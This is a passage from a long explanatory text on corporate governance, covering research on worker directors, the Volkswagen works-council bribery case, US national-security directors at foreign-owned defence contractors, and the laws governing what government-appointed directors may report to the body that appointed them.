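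Estimates by Jäger and colleagues imply that firms with worker directors had between 56% and 80% more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per employee. The margin of error was very wide, and some versions of the estimate only narrowly passed the usual tests of statistical significance. It is safer to conclude that worker directors did not deter investment than that they increased it by half or more.

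The evidence on outsourcing is weaker still. In the first draft of their study, in November 2019, Jäger and colleagues reported that firms with worker directors did much more of their work in-house, as one might expect if those directors resisted outsourcing. When they revised the study using a smaller set of firms over fewer years, the effect was close to zero. In the draft, they also found that worker seats led to supervisory boards with more women and fewer people with aristocratic titles.

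The main limitation of the wage comparison is the kind of company it covers. Most of its 229 stock corporations are unlisted, and fewer than 7% of the newer ones have 500 employees. It therefore provides little evidence about a company like Siemens, where workers have half the board seats.

### Why share prices seemed to tell a different story

An earlier study, Gorton and Schmid's *Class Struggle Inside the Firm* (2002), was much less favourable. It compared listed German companies whose workers had half the board seats with those whose workers had a third. The stock market valued the companies with equal representation 26% lower. Gorton and Schmid concluded that employees used their seats to redirect the firm's surplus to themselves, and perhaps to protect jobs at the expense of profit. They published a later version of the study as *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004).

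The two German studies measured different changes. Shareholders keep a comfortable majority when worker directors go from none to a third of the board, but depend on the chair's second vote when the share rises from a third to a half. Owners seem to care about the difference, since some German companies have converted to a European legal form before reaching 2,000 employees, which normally lets them keep a smaller share of worker directors as they grow.

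The studies also measured different outcomes. A company's share price can fall even if wages don't rise, for example because the board avoids redundancies or spends money on factories instead of dividends. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found no effect on profits, but they had no data on dividends or share values, so both results could be right. If worker directors preferred to keep money in the business, that could explain both the increase in machinery and the lower share price.

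But the 26% figure probably overstates the effect of the seats. Companies just above 2,000 employees differ from smaller ones in other ways, and firms near the threshold can cross it as they hire or shed staff. The 1994 cut-off avoids this problem because a company's founding date is fixed.

### Norway and Finland

In Norway, which has one-tier boards, workers can demand a seat once a company has 30 employees. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, found that people at companies with worker directors earned about 16% more per hour. This simple comparison can mislead, because workers who moved into such a company gained only about 4% compared with colleagues who moved elsewhere. Pay was also safer at companies with worker directors. When the value of a firm's output fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% at these companies,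 compared with 0.9% at companies without worker directors.

Worker directors did not cause the higher pay at companies that had them. Many more companies have worker directors just above the 30-employee threshold than just below it, but wages do not jump there. Pay also did not change noticeably after a company elected its first worker director. Blandhol and colleagues found that the pay advantage disappeared once they allowed for company size and union membership. Larger and more unionised companies pay better and tend to have worker directors.

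A milder Finnish law, which took effect in 1991, gave workers at companies with 150 or more employees a right to representation but left the form to negotiation. If the two sides could not agree, workers got a fifth of the seats on a body that the company chose, but they had no say over managers' appointments or employees' wages. In practice, most representatives sat with the management team, where they could speak but almost never vote.

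*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies that had been above and below the threshold in 1988. Output per worker rose by about 7% more at the companies the law covered. The share of employees who lost their jobs each year fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Wages rose by perhaps 2%, though this result was borderline. The version published in 2025 reported the same pattern for productivity and job losses. Finland was in a deep recession in the early 1990s, so the effect on jobs might be smaller in normal times.

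### Weak seats, useful information, or nothing left to fix

Finnish representatives did not think they had much power. Of 111 who answered a survey in 2020, fewer than one in twenty thought they could influence decisions on investment or outsourcing. One said that "everything comes already decided". But several said that managers wanted to hear what employees thought, and that they could pass information in both directions. This can help even when representatives have no vote. A manager who learns early that a new shift pattern isn't working can fix it, and employees who have seen the order book may accept shorter hours instead of redundancies.

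Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, offer several explanations for why codetermination generally has small effects. Worker directors are nearly always in a minority. Many European employers already consult their staff informally, so a formal seat adds little. Sectoral wage bargaining and strong labour laws may also have dealt with the problems that worker directors would otherwise tackle.

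Worker directors' weakness is the most convincing explanation for their lack of any effect on wages. German supervisory boards do not set ordinary employees' pay, and shareholders' directors can outvote worker directors on anything that matters to shareholders. Most votes on these boards are reportedly unanimous, which may mean that the two sides compromise beforehand or that worker directors see no point in voting against proposals that will pass anyway. But weakness cannot explain the Finnish gain in productivity, since worker representatives there had even less power, and information is a better explanation for that gain.

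The idea that cooperation already existed fits Germany, where works councils handle many workplace disputes before they reach a board. It fits Finland less well, because nearly all Finnish companies of that size already had shop-floor representatives, yet the new law still seems to have helped. Jäger and Schoefer also point to a recent study of large French companies, which had to add worker directors in 2015. The study found similarly modest effects, even though French industrial relations are much more hostile.

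### The Volkswagen affair

Volkswagen's labour representatives had far more power than most. Workers held ten of the twenty seats on its supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder, had two more and often sided with them. A special law on the company also requires two thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the ten worker directors could block such a plan by themselves.

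Klaus Volkert led the works council and sat on the supervisory board. Peter Hartz, the management board member responsible for personnel, needed his cooperation. Over about a decade, Hartz had the company pay Volkert nearly €2 million in secret bonuses. One of Hartz's staff, Klaus-Joachim Gebauer, spent company money on luxury trips and prostitutes for labour representatives.

The affair came out in the summer of 2005, after an investigation into other managers' private business dealings. Hartz resigned that July. In January 2007 a court in Braunschweig gave him a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of €576,000. In 2008 it sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison.

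This was a crude form of co-optation, because a manager was secretly adding to Volkert's income while Volkert was supposed to help oversee the managers. It is unclear what Volkswagen got in return, because prosecutors did not have to show that he had changed a particular vote. The employees who elected him could have replaced him, but only if they had known about the money.

Defenders of codetermination reasonably call the affair an exception. German law already banned special favours for works council members, the courts punished the people responsible, and most of Volkswagen's worker directors faced no charges. Hundreds of other companies give workers half the seats without any comparable scandal. Volkswagen's managers also had an unusually strong motive to grant such favours, since at most companies they could have outvoted a difficult worker director.

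Siemens also secretly financed an employee association that was friendlier to management than IG Metall, and in 2008 a court sent the association's former head to prison. In January 2023 Germany's highest criminal court overturned the acquittals of four former Volkswagen managers accused of overpaying works council members in later years, and ordered a new trial. The prostitutes and secret bonuses may well have been exceptional, but managers at other companies also have reasons to keep labour leaders happy, and generous pay is an easier way to do it.

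### What worker directors have behind them

There is little research on whether worker directors protect anyone outside the company. Employees often share the shareholders' interest in a profitable product, even a harmful one. Worker directors held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board when the company sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, although this does not show that they knew about the software.

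A public director might care more about such harms but would have much less support. Worker directors are elected by employees who know the company, meet every day and can campaign against a representative who lets them down. The general public cannot do this, since most people would not know the name of a public director at a bank or a power company, let alone how that person had voted. If a minister or regulator chooses the director for them, the director has to satisfy the appointer instead.

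Unions also find candidates, train them and give them access to lawyers and economists. Blandhol and colleagues note that unions in Norway may also help organise the elections. German unions expect their members on supervisory boards to give most of their fees to a foundation that pays for research and training. This makes the seat less valuable to them, so they have less reason to please management. Ireland's public interest directors, by contrast, kept their fees and had no organisation to train them or tell them what to look for.

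The works council may be the hardest of these advantages to replace. German worker directors usually sit on it, and it has its own rights to information about working hours, safety and staffing. If managers tell the supervisory board that a factory is running smoothly, a worker director may already have heard otherwise from its workers. The officials on the Post Office board had no such source. To check what managers told them, they would have needed their own contacts among the subpostmasters, or staff with the right to visit branches and inspect the accounts.

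## Directors approved by the US government for national security

The US government approves some of the directors at foreign-owned defence contractors. Unlike the officials on the Post Office board, these directors have help checking what managers tell them. Federal inspectors visit the company, its security officer advises the directors, and a government agency meets them at least once a year. The directors also have a narrower job: to keep the foreign owner away from military secrets and stop it from disrupting secret work.

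### Four ways to limit a foreign owner

An American company needs a security clearance to work on a classified contract. It cannot get one while a foreign owner has the power to obtain secrets through it or to harm its performance of the contract, but it can resolve this by accepting an agreement that limits the owner's power. According to GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), 54 foreign-owned contractors were working under the stricter kinds of agreement in August 1994. They held 657 classified contracts worth $5.4 billion.

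The federal rule, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, describes several arrangements. For most contractors, the Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) negotiates which one applies. The table lists the arrangements from loosest to strictest and includes the usual board seats for each, taken from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Arrangement | Owner's position | Directors who represent the owner | Directors the government approves |
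|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | None | None |
| Security control agreement | Entitled to a director, but not in control | Allowed | At least one |
| Special security agreement | In control | One or two | Three |
| Proxy agreement | In control | None | Three |

In a board resolution, the company names its foreign shareholders and certifies that they will not see classified information. Two intermediate arrangements add outside directors, who are American citizens with security clearances, to balance the foreign owner's directors. Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps its shares but gives its voting rights to three proxy holders, who also become directors. The company still needs the owner's consent for a few major steps, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of a substantial part of its assets.

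An owner might accept a proxy agreement because it makes the company eligible for more contracts. A company with a special security agreement, but not one with a proxy agreement, may need a government finding that its access serves the national interest before it can see the most sensitive material, such as top secret documents or nuclear weapons data.

### Who chooses the directors, and whom they serve

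Under the template in DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, the owner nominates the first three proxy holders, but none can take office until the agency approves them. They must live in the United States and have had no earlier job, contract or financial tie with the company or its owner. A sample letter from the Defense Security Service, as DCSA was then called, applied the same test to a nominee's immediate family. James Brooks, the Union Pacific director who put his shares in his son-in-law's name, could not have truthfully met that test.

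When a proxy holder leaves, the other two nominate a successor. The owner can reject two candidates without giving a reason. The third takes the seat if DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals to DCSA with reasonable cause. The owner can dismiss a proxy holder only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or, with DCSA's permission, for breaking the agreement. The company pays the proxy holders on terms they negotiate with the owner, and nobody can change those terms while they serve, so the owner can't use pay to reward or punish them. However, proxy holders who want another term after the usual five years need a new nomination.

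Outside directors under special security agreements used to be easier to remove. In the agreements GAO examined in the 1990s, the owner could replace any director for any reason. The Defense Department then drafted new terms that required government approval to remove one. Company lawyers now worry about how hard it is to remove a problematic outside director, who may complain to the government that the owner is exerting improper control (Brower and Capito, 2025, *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*).

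Unlike the agreement at Footprint, the proxy agreement states whom the directors must serve. Proxy holders must act in what they believe is the US national interest and, where that allows, in the best interests of the company and its shareholders. They must also try to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* uses milder wording for both outside directors and proxy holders, who should serve the company in a way consistent with national security.

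The Defense Security Service admits that these directors' position is awkward. Its *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) told boards to be ready to "serve multiple masters". The owner's and the government's interests often coincide, since a contractor that leaks secrets will lose business. They conflict when, for example, the owner could save money by closing a workshop that a classified programme depends on. A proxy holder at least has written instructions about which interest comes first.

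### What the directors know and what they can stop

The government-approved directors and the company's executives with security clearances form a government security committee, which oversees classified work and technology subject to export controls. Directors who represent the owner cannot join. The committee decides how much notice the owner's staff must give before a visit, and it supervises a plan covering emails, telephone calls and video meetings between the two companies.

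Three outside directors have a majority on this committee, because only one or two executives sit on it with them. But on the full board, two executives and two of the owner's directors can outvote them four to three. A special security agreement therefore gives outside directors more power over secrets than over business strategy. Proxy holders have much more power, because they control the owner's votes and can dismiss the other directors.

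Unlike most directors, outside directors and proxy holders have to report to the government. They submit an annual compliance report and tell DCSA about attempts to break the agreement. Proxy holders must also keep minutes of their meetings and copies of all their communications for DCSA to read on request. The owner, by contrast, receives the company's annual audit only after the proxy holders have removed anything the owner isn't allowed to know, and it needs DCSA's written approval to read the proxy holders' operating procedures.

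### What auditors found

GAO (1990) told Congress that defence officials knew of no secrets leaked under special security agreements. But most of the current and former officials it cited thought the policy was inadequate for the number of agreements and the amount of information at risk.

In its 1996 audit, GAO examined 14 companies more closely. At most of them, the government-approved directors did little beyond attending four meetings a year and checking that the company had security policies. They did not check whether anyone followed those policies. They mostly relied on the company's security officer to make visits, and that officer generally knew little about the company's business or its defence programmes.

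At one company with a special security agreement, the owner's representatives made 236 visits in a year, lasting about seven days on average, which is equivalent to four or five visitors on site every day. Reports written after such visits usually named the people and the programme they had discussed but left out the technical content, so a director monitoring the visits could not have told from the reports whether anyone had disclosed more than was allowed.

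Some directors had conflicts of interest. At two companies, a proxy holder was also the chief executive. These men received up to $50,000 a year to protect the government's interests and more than $100,000 to run the company.

In another case, the owners of two companies used export licences to obtain unclassified technology that the companies' executives wanted to keep. One company then had to compete for a US Army contract against its owner, which was offering the same technology. The agreements did not cover unclassified technology, so the company would have lost its advantage even if the directors had done their job perfectly. Newer agreements do cover technology subject to export controls, though such a transfer would still be legal with a licence.

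GAO's findings are limited because it did not choose the 14 companies at random or try to establish whether any secrets had reached the owners. The Defense Department accepted that some directors needed to be more active but denied that most did little. However, its own agencies had surveyed foreign-owned contractors in 1993 and similarly found that the most successful directors had set up their own ways to check on security, while those who relied mainly on the company's managers did worse. A few of the directors GAO studied, for instance, interviewed engineers who had met the owner's staff.

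GAO recommended that these directors certify their independence from the owner every year. The Defense Department disagreed, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. The proxy template now partly meets the recommendation by requiring proxy holders to reaffirm their responsibilities annually and barring them from forming any other relationship with the company.

In 2005 GAO's *Industrial Security* concluded that the Defense Department still could not ensure that its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient. The agency responsible oversaw more than 11,000 sites. In its 2018 paper, the agency said it planned to reject most nominees who sat on more than three other boards, require boards to assess their directors' performance, and withdraw approval from ineffective directors. There is little public evidence about whether directors have become more active since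 then.

### Why companies comply

If a company breaks its agreement or refuses to negotiate one in good faith, the government can end its access to classified information. A company that sells mainly to the armed forces might not survive that, so its owner has a strong reason to tolerate directors it cannot control. None of the other governments with directors on company boards had a threat quite like this, and Ireland's finance minister, for example, could not realistically have closed Bank of Ireland for paying bonuses.

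The threat is weaker when the government needs the company. Some of the contractors GAO examined made flight controls for the B-2 bomber or maintained the military's worldwide command system, and the armed forces could not have replaced them quickly. The government had also let 12 of the 33 companies with special security agreements work on contracts normally closed to them.

The system may soon cover many more companies. A rule proposed in May 2026 would make many contractors disclose foreign ownership even for unclassified work and, where necessary, accept measures to limit it (Fagan 2026, *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*).

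### Security directors at Sprint and the plan for TikTok

The government can also require a company with no classified contracts to have a government-approved director. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign takeovers and can attach conditions. When the Japanese group SoftBank bought control of the mobile operator Sprint in 2013, it agreed that Sprint's board would include a government-approved security director. Sprint chose Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The agreement also gave the government a say over some of Sprint's equipment suppliers.

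CFIUS can fine companies that break such agreements. In 2024 it disclosed an $8.5 million penalty in a case where the majority shareholders had all of a company's independent directors removed, which left the security director's post empty and the board's compliance committee defunct. The proxy template guards against this by delaying a dismissal until a qualified successor is identified.

TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, proposed a stricter version in 2022. Directors approved by the US government would have run a separate subsidiary holding Americans' data, and ByteDance would have had no part in governing it. The government rejected the plan, partly because it doubted that anyone could monitor compliance across so much software and data. In 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control.

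The sale closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of a new American joint venture, and the software company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, took 15% each. The venture's seven-member board has an American majority and includes TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, and executives from all three investors. The White House had said before the deal that the government would take no board seat. The final arrangement therefore relies mainly on the new owners, who have commercial reasons to keep the app popular and legal reasons to limit ByteDance's role.

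### Government shareholdings at Intel and Trilogy Metals

In 2025 the US government also began buying shares in companies it considered important to national security. The chipmaker Intel (2025) reported that it signed an agreement with the Commerce Department on 22 August. The government agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake, buying 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each.

According to Intel, the government gets no board seat and no governance or information rights. It must also vote with Intel's board on most matters that need shareholders' approval. Large shareholders can usually put pressure on managers, but this commitment means the government would support the board in almost any dispute with other shareholders. The government also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its contract chipmaking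 business. The warrant discourages Intel from giving up its majority stake in that business.

The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, negotiated much more from Trilogy Metals, a small Canadian company with a half share in copper and cobalt deposits in Alaska. The department announced that it would invest $35.6 million for 10% of the company, plus warrants for another 7.5%. Trilogy Metals' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) sets out the terms of the agreements, signed on 28 August 2026. Completion still depended on several conditions, including stock exchange approval.

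- Until 6 October 2028, the department may name one director, who must be an independent third party. This director gets the same pay and access to committees as other independent directors.
- The department may also send an observer to board meetings while it owns at least eight million shares. It is buying about 16.4 million, so it could sell half and keep the observer.
- Trilogy needs the department's approval to borrow more than $1 billion before 2029, unless control of the company changes first.
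- Ambler Metals, the joint venture that holds the deposits, must adopt a security plan that the department approves.

If certain "restricted entities" together acquire 10% or more of Trilogy or its partner, South32, the department may appoint a special representative at Ambler Metals. The representative could veto certain decisions and break tied votes, but only for national security reasons. The government's golden share in US Steel gives it vetoes that don't depend on such an acquisition.

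The proxy agreement gives directors a special duty to the government, but the filing describes no such duty for Trilogy's new director. The department may learn more from its observer, although confidentiality terms apply and the board can exclude the observer from some discussions. Once the department has paid Trilogy, it will also have less leverage than the government has over a defence contractor, which needs its clearance for as long as it does secret work.

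## What a government-appointed director may learn and may report

A defence contractor's outside directors must report to the government. Most government-appointed directors have no such duty, and some would commit a crime by telling their minister too much. Company law deals separately with what directors may see, what they may pass on to the body that appointed them, and what that body may do with the information. A director can therefore have full access to a company's confidential information without the right to share any of it with the ministry.

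Suppose a manufacturer's managers send the board a confidential plan to close a plant that employs 2,000 people, and the board will vote three days later. A director appointed by the economy ministry wants to tell the ministry while it still has time to respond. Whether the director may do so depends on the country, and often on what the company and the ministry agreed years earlier.

### Seeing the plan

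A Delaware director's right to information is "essentially unfettered", as Judge Laster wrote in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (2013). Managers cannot give a document to some directors and withhold it from others. The right also covers confidential legal advice to the board, because the directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers.

Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of OTK, an investment firm that owned 13.9% of it. In March 2013 OTK announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then prepared a refinancing without telling Kalisman, and the company's lawyer assured him that no deal was under way. On 29 March the company sent him eleven documents totaling about 385 pages for a board meeting the next afternoon. He objected to the short notice, but every other director voted for the deal.

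Laster ruled that Kalisman could see the legal advice the company had received before that meeting. He also listed three limits on a director's access to such advice:

- The director may have agreed in advance to receive less.
- The board may openly set up a committee without the director, and the committee can then keep its own lawyers' advice to itself.
- Once the director and the company are clearly opponents in a dispute, the director can no longer expect to share the company's lawyers.

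The manufacturer's board could therefore assign the closure to a committee that excluded the ministry's director, provided it did so openly. It could not withhold the plan from the director merely because it feared a leak. The company can sue afterwards if a director misuses information, though Laster accepted that concrete evidence of planned misuse might justify withholding it. In an earlier case, a court found that a director wanted information for an improper purpose because a shareholder who hoped to sell had promised him a percentage of the price.

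A director may also have to go to court to enforce these rights, which can take longer than the three days the ministry's director has. Laster's ruling was quick by legal standards, but it came 18 days after the vote.

German managers must report more without being asked. The Stock Corporation Act, as quoted in Rose & Partner's *Information Rights and Duties of the Management Board and Supervisory Board*, requires them to report on planned business policy, including investment and personnel planning, and to explain any departure from earlier targets. A large closure should therefore appear in these reports before the board votes on it, which would give the ministry's director more than three days' notice.

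### Germany's exception for state nominees

A member of a German supervisory board who discloses a company secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year, or two years if the company is listed. Either maximum rises by a year if the member did it for payment or to harm someone. According to the juris translation of the act, prosecutors can act only if the company asks them to, and the managers make that request when the suspect sits on the supervisory board. In the plant example, the managers whose plan had leaked would decide whether to request prosecution.

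Section 394 exempts members who owe their seats to a public authority from the duty of secrecy in their reports to that authority. The translation says "local authority", but the German term also covers the federal government and the states. Members must still leave out company secrets that are irrelevant to the report's purpose. The exemption applies only if they have a duty to report, which can come from a law, the company's by-laws, or an agreement reported to the supervisory board in writing.

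If the manufacturer's by-laws require the ministry's director to report on jobs and investment, the director can send the ministry the closure plan. The report can give the number of redundancies and the expected savings, but should probably omit the prices that individual customers pay. Without this duty to report, the director could commit a crime by telling the minister about the plan. The section of the act that permits such reports is among its rules for companies in which public authorities own shares, so a public-interest director at a company with no state shareholding probably could not rely on it.

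Worker directors on the same board have the same duty of secrecy, but no exception to it. They also read the plan on Monday, but they may not warn the people whose jobs it would end. A separate law gives employees some protection by requiring companies to inform the works council about a planned closure in good time. A worker director who also sits on the works council may therefore hear about the closure twice, and be free to discuss it with the other members only after the company has told them.

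### Delaware's cases on telling the appointer

Delaware has no statute like section 394, so its judges have worked out the rules in disputes between companies and investors. The court case that most clearly supports letting directors share information with the investor that appointed them involved a joint venture that made car sunroofs. A German company, Webasto AG, owned half of it and appointed three of its six directors, including Webasto's chief executive, Franz-Josef Kortüm. The joint venture had budgeted for a profit of $21 million in 1998 and made $2.1 million. Kortüm asked to see its books, and the other owner, which ran the business from day to day, agreed on condition that he told Webasto nothing.

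The judge rejected that condition in 2000 (FindLaw, *Franz-Josef Kortum and Webasto AG Fahrzeugtechnik v. Webasto Sunroofs Inc*). Kortüm had duties to both companies, and unless those duties conflicted, he had to tell Webasto what he learned. The other owner argued that Webasto planned to compete with the joint venture, but the judge found most of its evidence speculative. The judge barred Kortüm and Webasto only from passing information to one Webasto subsidiary, which already sold sunroofs in the United States.

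The American investor Carl Icahn tested the limits of this reasoning. His funds owned about 1.4% of Illumina, a DNA-sequencing company, and in 2023 they nominated Andrew Teno, an employee of another Icahn firm, for its board. The shareholders elected him. Teno then gave Icahn confidential legal papers about Illumina's purchase of a cancer-testing company, and the funds used them in a lawsuit against other directors.

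Fioravanti (2024), in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, ordered the funds to remove the material from their complaint. He found that earlier cases allowed sharing if the shareholder has the power to choose the director, by contract or through its votes, or if the director also controls the shareholder or owes it a fiduciary duty, as Kortüm did. Judges have observed that such a director has "only one brain" and cannot forget at one company what they learned at another. Teno met neither test, and he had also agreed to a code of conduct that barred him from sharing confidential information. Delaware's Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Icahn Loses Appeal of Order in Ongoing Delaware Illumina Suit*.

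If the manufacturer is a Delaware company and a shareholder agreement lets the ministry choose a director, that director can probably tell the ministry about the plant without the board's permission. If the ministry only suggested a name and other shareholders elected that person, the director, like Teno, needs the board's permission. A senior official who runs the ministry's shareholdings might be able to use the "one brain" argument, but a junior official's position looks more like Teno's.

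There are two reasons for caution. The appointer was an investor or a business in every case Fioravanti reviewed, and he said the court had no bright-line rule. The ministry's interests may also conflict with the company's more obviously than Webasto's did. Webasto earned a quarter of its profits from the joint venture, so it had little reason to damage the venture. If a ministry has publicly promised to fight every factory closure, the board would have a much better argument for keeping information from it.

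Lawyers also disagree about the general rule. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director who is understood to represent it. He didn't need to apply this rule because Kalisman had promised not to share the legal advice with OTK. National Law Review's *Must Designated Business and Corporate Directors Keep Secret* argues that Laster's statement appears to contradict a 1993 Delaware decision.

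### Britain and New Zealand

Britain's *Companies Act* has no special rule on what directors may tell whoever nominated them. Directors must keep the company's information confidential unless the company consents, which it can do in its constitution, in an agreement with the appointer, or by a decision of the board. If a ministry negotiated such a clause when it bought its shares, its director can report to it without first asking the board. Otherwise the director has to ask the board for permission, which reveals the intention to involve the government.

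Under the British duty of independent judgment, the director may listen to the ministry's reply and even agree with it. But a director who votes against the closure simply because the ministry told them to usually breaches that duty.

New Zealand addresses this situation directly in section 145 of the *Companies Act 1993*, which lets directors disclose information to a person whose interests they represent, unless the board has prohibited it. The company must record the recipient's name in its register of directors' interests. Directors may also disclose information when another law requires it.

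A New Zealand director can pass information to the ministry without asking anyone, unless the board has already forbidden it. Managers who expect trouble over a plan could ask the board for a ban before they send it out. The default still favours the appointer, because the other directors must openly decide to withhold information from the ministry. They can also check the register afterwards to see who received the information.

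### What the ministry may do with the plan

Once the ministry has the plan, it could try to change the board's choice without giving its director any orders. Suppose the closure would save the company €20 million a year, and the ministry offers support worth €25 million a year to keep the plant open. The company is then better off accepting, and the director can vote against the closure out of loyalty to the company. European rules on state aid make a firm offer by Thursday unlikely, but the ministry could ask the board to wait.

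The state could not pass the plan to the local mayor or a newspaper. Under section 395 of the German act, officials who manage the state's shares, or who audit the company or its state-nominated directors, must keep the company secrets they learn from these reports, though they may pass them on in the course of their official duties. If they publish an audit, they must leave the secrets out. Fioravanti noted that in Delaware, too, a shareholder who is allowed to receive information from its director may not freely pass it on.

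If the company's shares trade on an exchange, insider-trading law adds another limit. News of a large closure could move the share price, so the ministry should not buy or sell shares until the company announces it. Fioravanti noted that shareholders who get information from their director count as insiders, and thought most activist investors would therefore prefer not to have it. A finance ministry preparing to auction shares, as Germany's did at Commerzbank in 2024, has the same reason to prefer that its directors not share inside information with it.

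New Zealand's company law has a separate rule for shares that do not trade on a licensed market. Directors with private knowledge may sell these shares only at or below a fair value that takes account of everything they know. If a director sells shares for $10 each when a planned closure makes them worth $7, the buyer can claim $3 a share.

Disclosing confidential board information can also be a crime, even if the director never trades on it. A staff-elected director of RealDanmark, a listed Danish financial company, told the head of his union that the board had decided to open merger talks with Danske Bank. He later passed on the timing of the announcement and the share exchange ratio. A union employee used the information to buy RealDanmark shares, according to Mondaq's *The Duty of Secrecy of Employee Representatives*. Prosecutors charged the director with unlawful disclosure, which carried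 a maximum penalty of 18 months in prison, according to BAILII.

A Danish court consulted the EU's Court of Justice, which held that such a disclosure is lawful only if it is closely linked to the director's duties and strictly necessary for carrying them out. The lower Danish courts fined the director 5,000 kroner. According to Mondaq, Denmark's Supreme Court cleared him because, given the Danish law's purpose and history, an employee representative could generally discuss a significant merger with his union's chairman. A government-appointed director who tells a ministry about a plant closure would need a similar argument, which would be much easier to make if the director had a written duty to report.

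Freedom-of-information law, however, can make public what a director passes to the ministry. In Britain and the United States, anyone can ask a government department for the documents it holds. Both countries exempt confidential business information, but once a company's papers reach the ministry, officials and courts decide whether the exemption applies. A request is unlikely to reveal the plan before Thursday, since departments normally have 20 working days to answer. The greater risk is that a journalist later asks what the minister knew about the closure and when.

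The prospect of disclosure gives directors and officials a reason to avoid written reports. Britain's freedom of information law covers only recorded information, so nobody can use it to obtain what a director tells an official by telephone unless someone takes notes. But the OECD wants state owners to avoid such unrecorded contact, and in Germany it may fall outside the confidentiality exception for state nominees. A written report is safer for the director and easier to check later, though it is more likely to become public.

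### Reporting too much or too little

If a director sends the ministry everything and a closure plan reaches a newspaper, the managers cannot lawfully stop sending the director board papers, but they can decide what goes into those papers and when. Next time, they might settle a closure privately with the chair and send out hundreds of pages the night before the vote. The board can also move sensitive business to a committee, as the Second Bank of the United States had done before its government directors reported to President Jackson in 1833.

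A director who openly opposes the board can also lose access to information. Kalisman lost his right to see the company's legal advice on the refinancing once he and the board had become opponents. A ministry's director who fights the plant closure hard enough might likewise lose the right to see the board's legal advice on it.

A director who reports nothing to the ministry will have an easier time with managers, but the ministry won't learn about a planned closure, for example, until the workers do. The ministry might even be worse off than if it had no director on the board, if ministers assume that a director would have warned them of any problems, as they may have at the Post Office.

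Agreeing on the terms in advance helps with both problems. The Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) advises companies and appointers to do this before a conflict arises. An agreement could say, for example, that the director will tell one named official about any plan to cut more than 500 jobs, but will not report customers' prices or product designs. Managers would then know what the ministry would hear, and would have less reason to hide everything else. They might still call the closure a "capacity review" or split it into five cuts of 400 jobs, so the agreement would also need to let the director report plans that seem designed to avoid the threshold.

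If nobody has agreed any terms, the director can ask the board on Monday to let the ministry know. The company can usually agree to share its own secrets, and it may prefer to brief the ministry itself, though its managers would then choose what to emphasise. If the board refuses, the ministry will probably hear nothing until the announcement, but the director can have the refusal recorded in the minutes and vote against the plan on Thursday if it seems bad for the company.

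## Whether management wins over outside directors

Managers may win over a government-appointed director, who then reports very little to the ministry despite having a clear right to do so. The standard account of how organisations win people over comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in its early years.

### Selznick at TVA

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership to head off threats to its stability or existence. TVA was a new federal agency in a region suspicious of Washington. It ran its fertiliser programme through the state agricultural colleges and their county agents. In return, the colleges and their political allies, who mostly spoke for better-off farmers, defended TVA.

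Formal co-optation, in Selznick's terms, gives outsiders a public position but little power. TVA encouraged farmers to form local associations that helped with the programme, which made the programme look locally run while the county agents still made the main decisions. Informal co-optation gives real influence to people strong enough to cause trouble, usually without public acknowledgement. The colleges had and used this kind of influence. Selznick found that TVA bought less land around its reservoirs for public use than it first intended, and that it sided against other federal agencies trying to help poor tenant farmers.

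Historians have since questioned how much co-optation explains. *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the TVA's origins, puts more weight on the political conflicts of the 1930s and on "ruthless domination".

A public-interest director whom colleagues can always outvote is at risk of formal co-optation, because the company gets credit for having such a director and gives up little. Research on company boards mostly uses "co-optation" more narrowly, to mean that the directors who are supposed to oversee a chief executive become loyal to that executive. This research suggests five ways this could happen.

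| Mechanism | How it weakens a director | Does it still apply if a public body appoints the director? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The chief executive helps to choose directors, who feel loyal in return | Less, unless managers suggest the candidates |
| Friendship | Directors are reluctant to punish someone they like | Yes |
| Pay and reappointment | A critic may lose fees and future seats | Depends on who sets the fees and renews the term |
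| Information | Directors see what managers show them | Yes, unless they have staff or inspectors of their own |
| Pressure to agree | A director with doubts assumes that nobody shares them | Yes |

None of these requires anything as crude as Volkswagen's secret bonuses or James Brooks's shares in Crédit Mobilier.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) counted directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. They reasoned that chief executives usually have a say in who joins, even where a committee of independent directors makes the nominations. Their data covered about 1,500 American listed companies a year from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% had joined after the chief executive took office.

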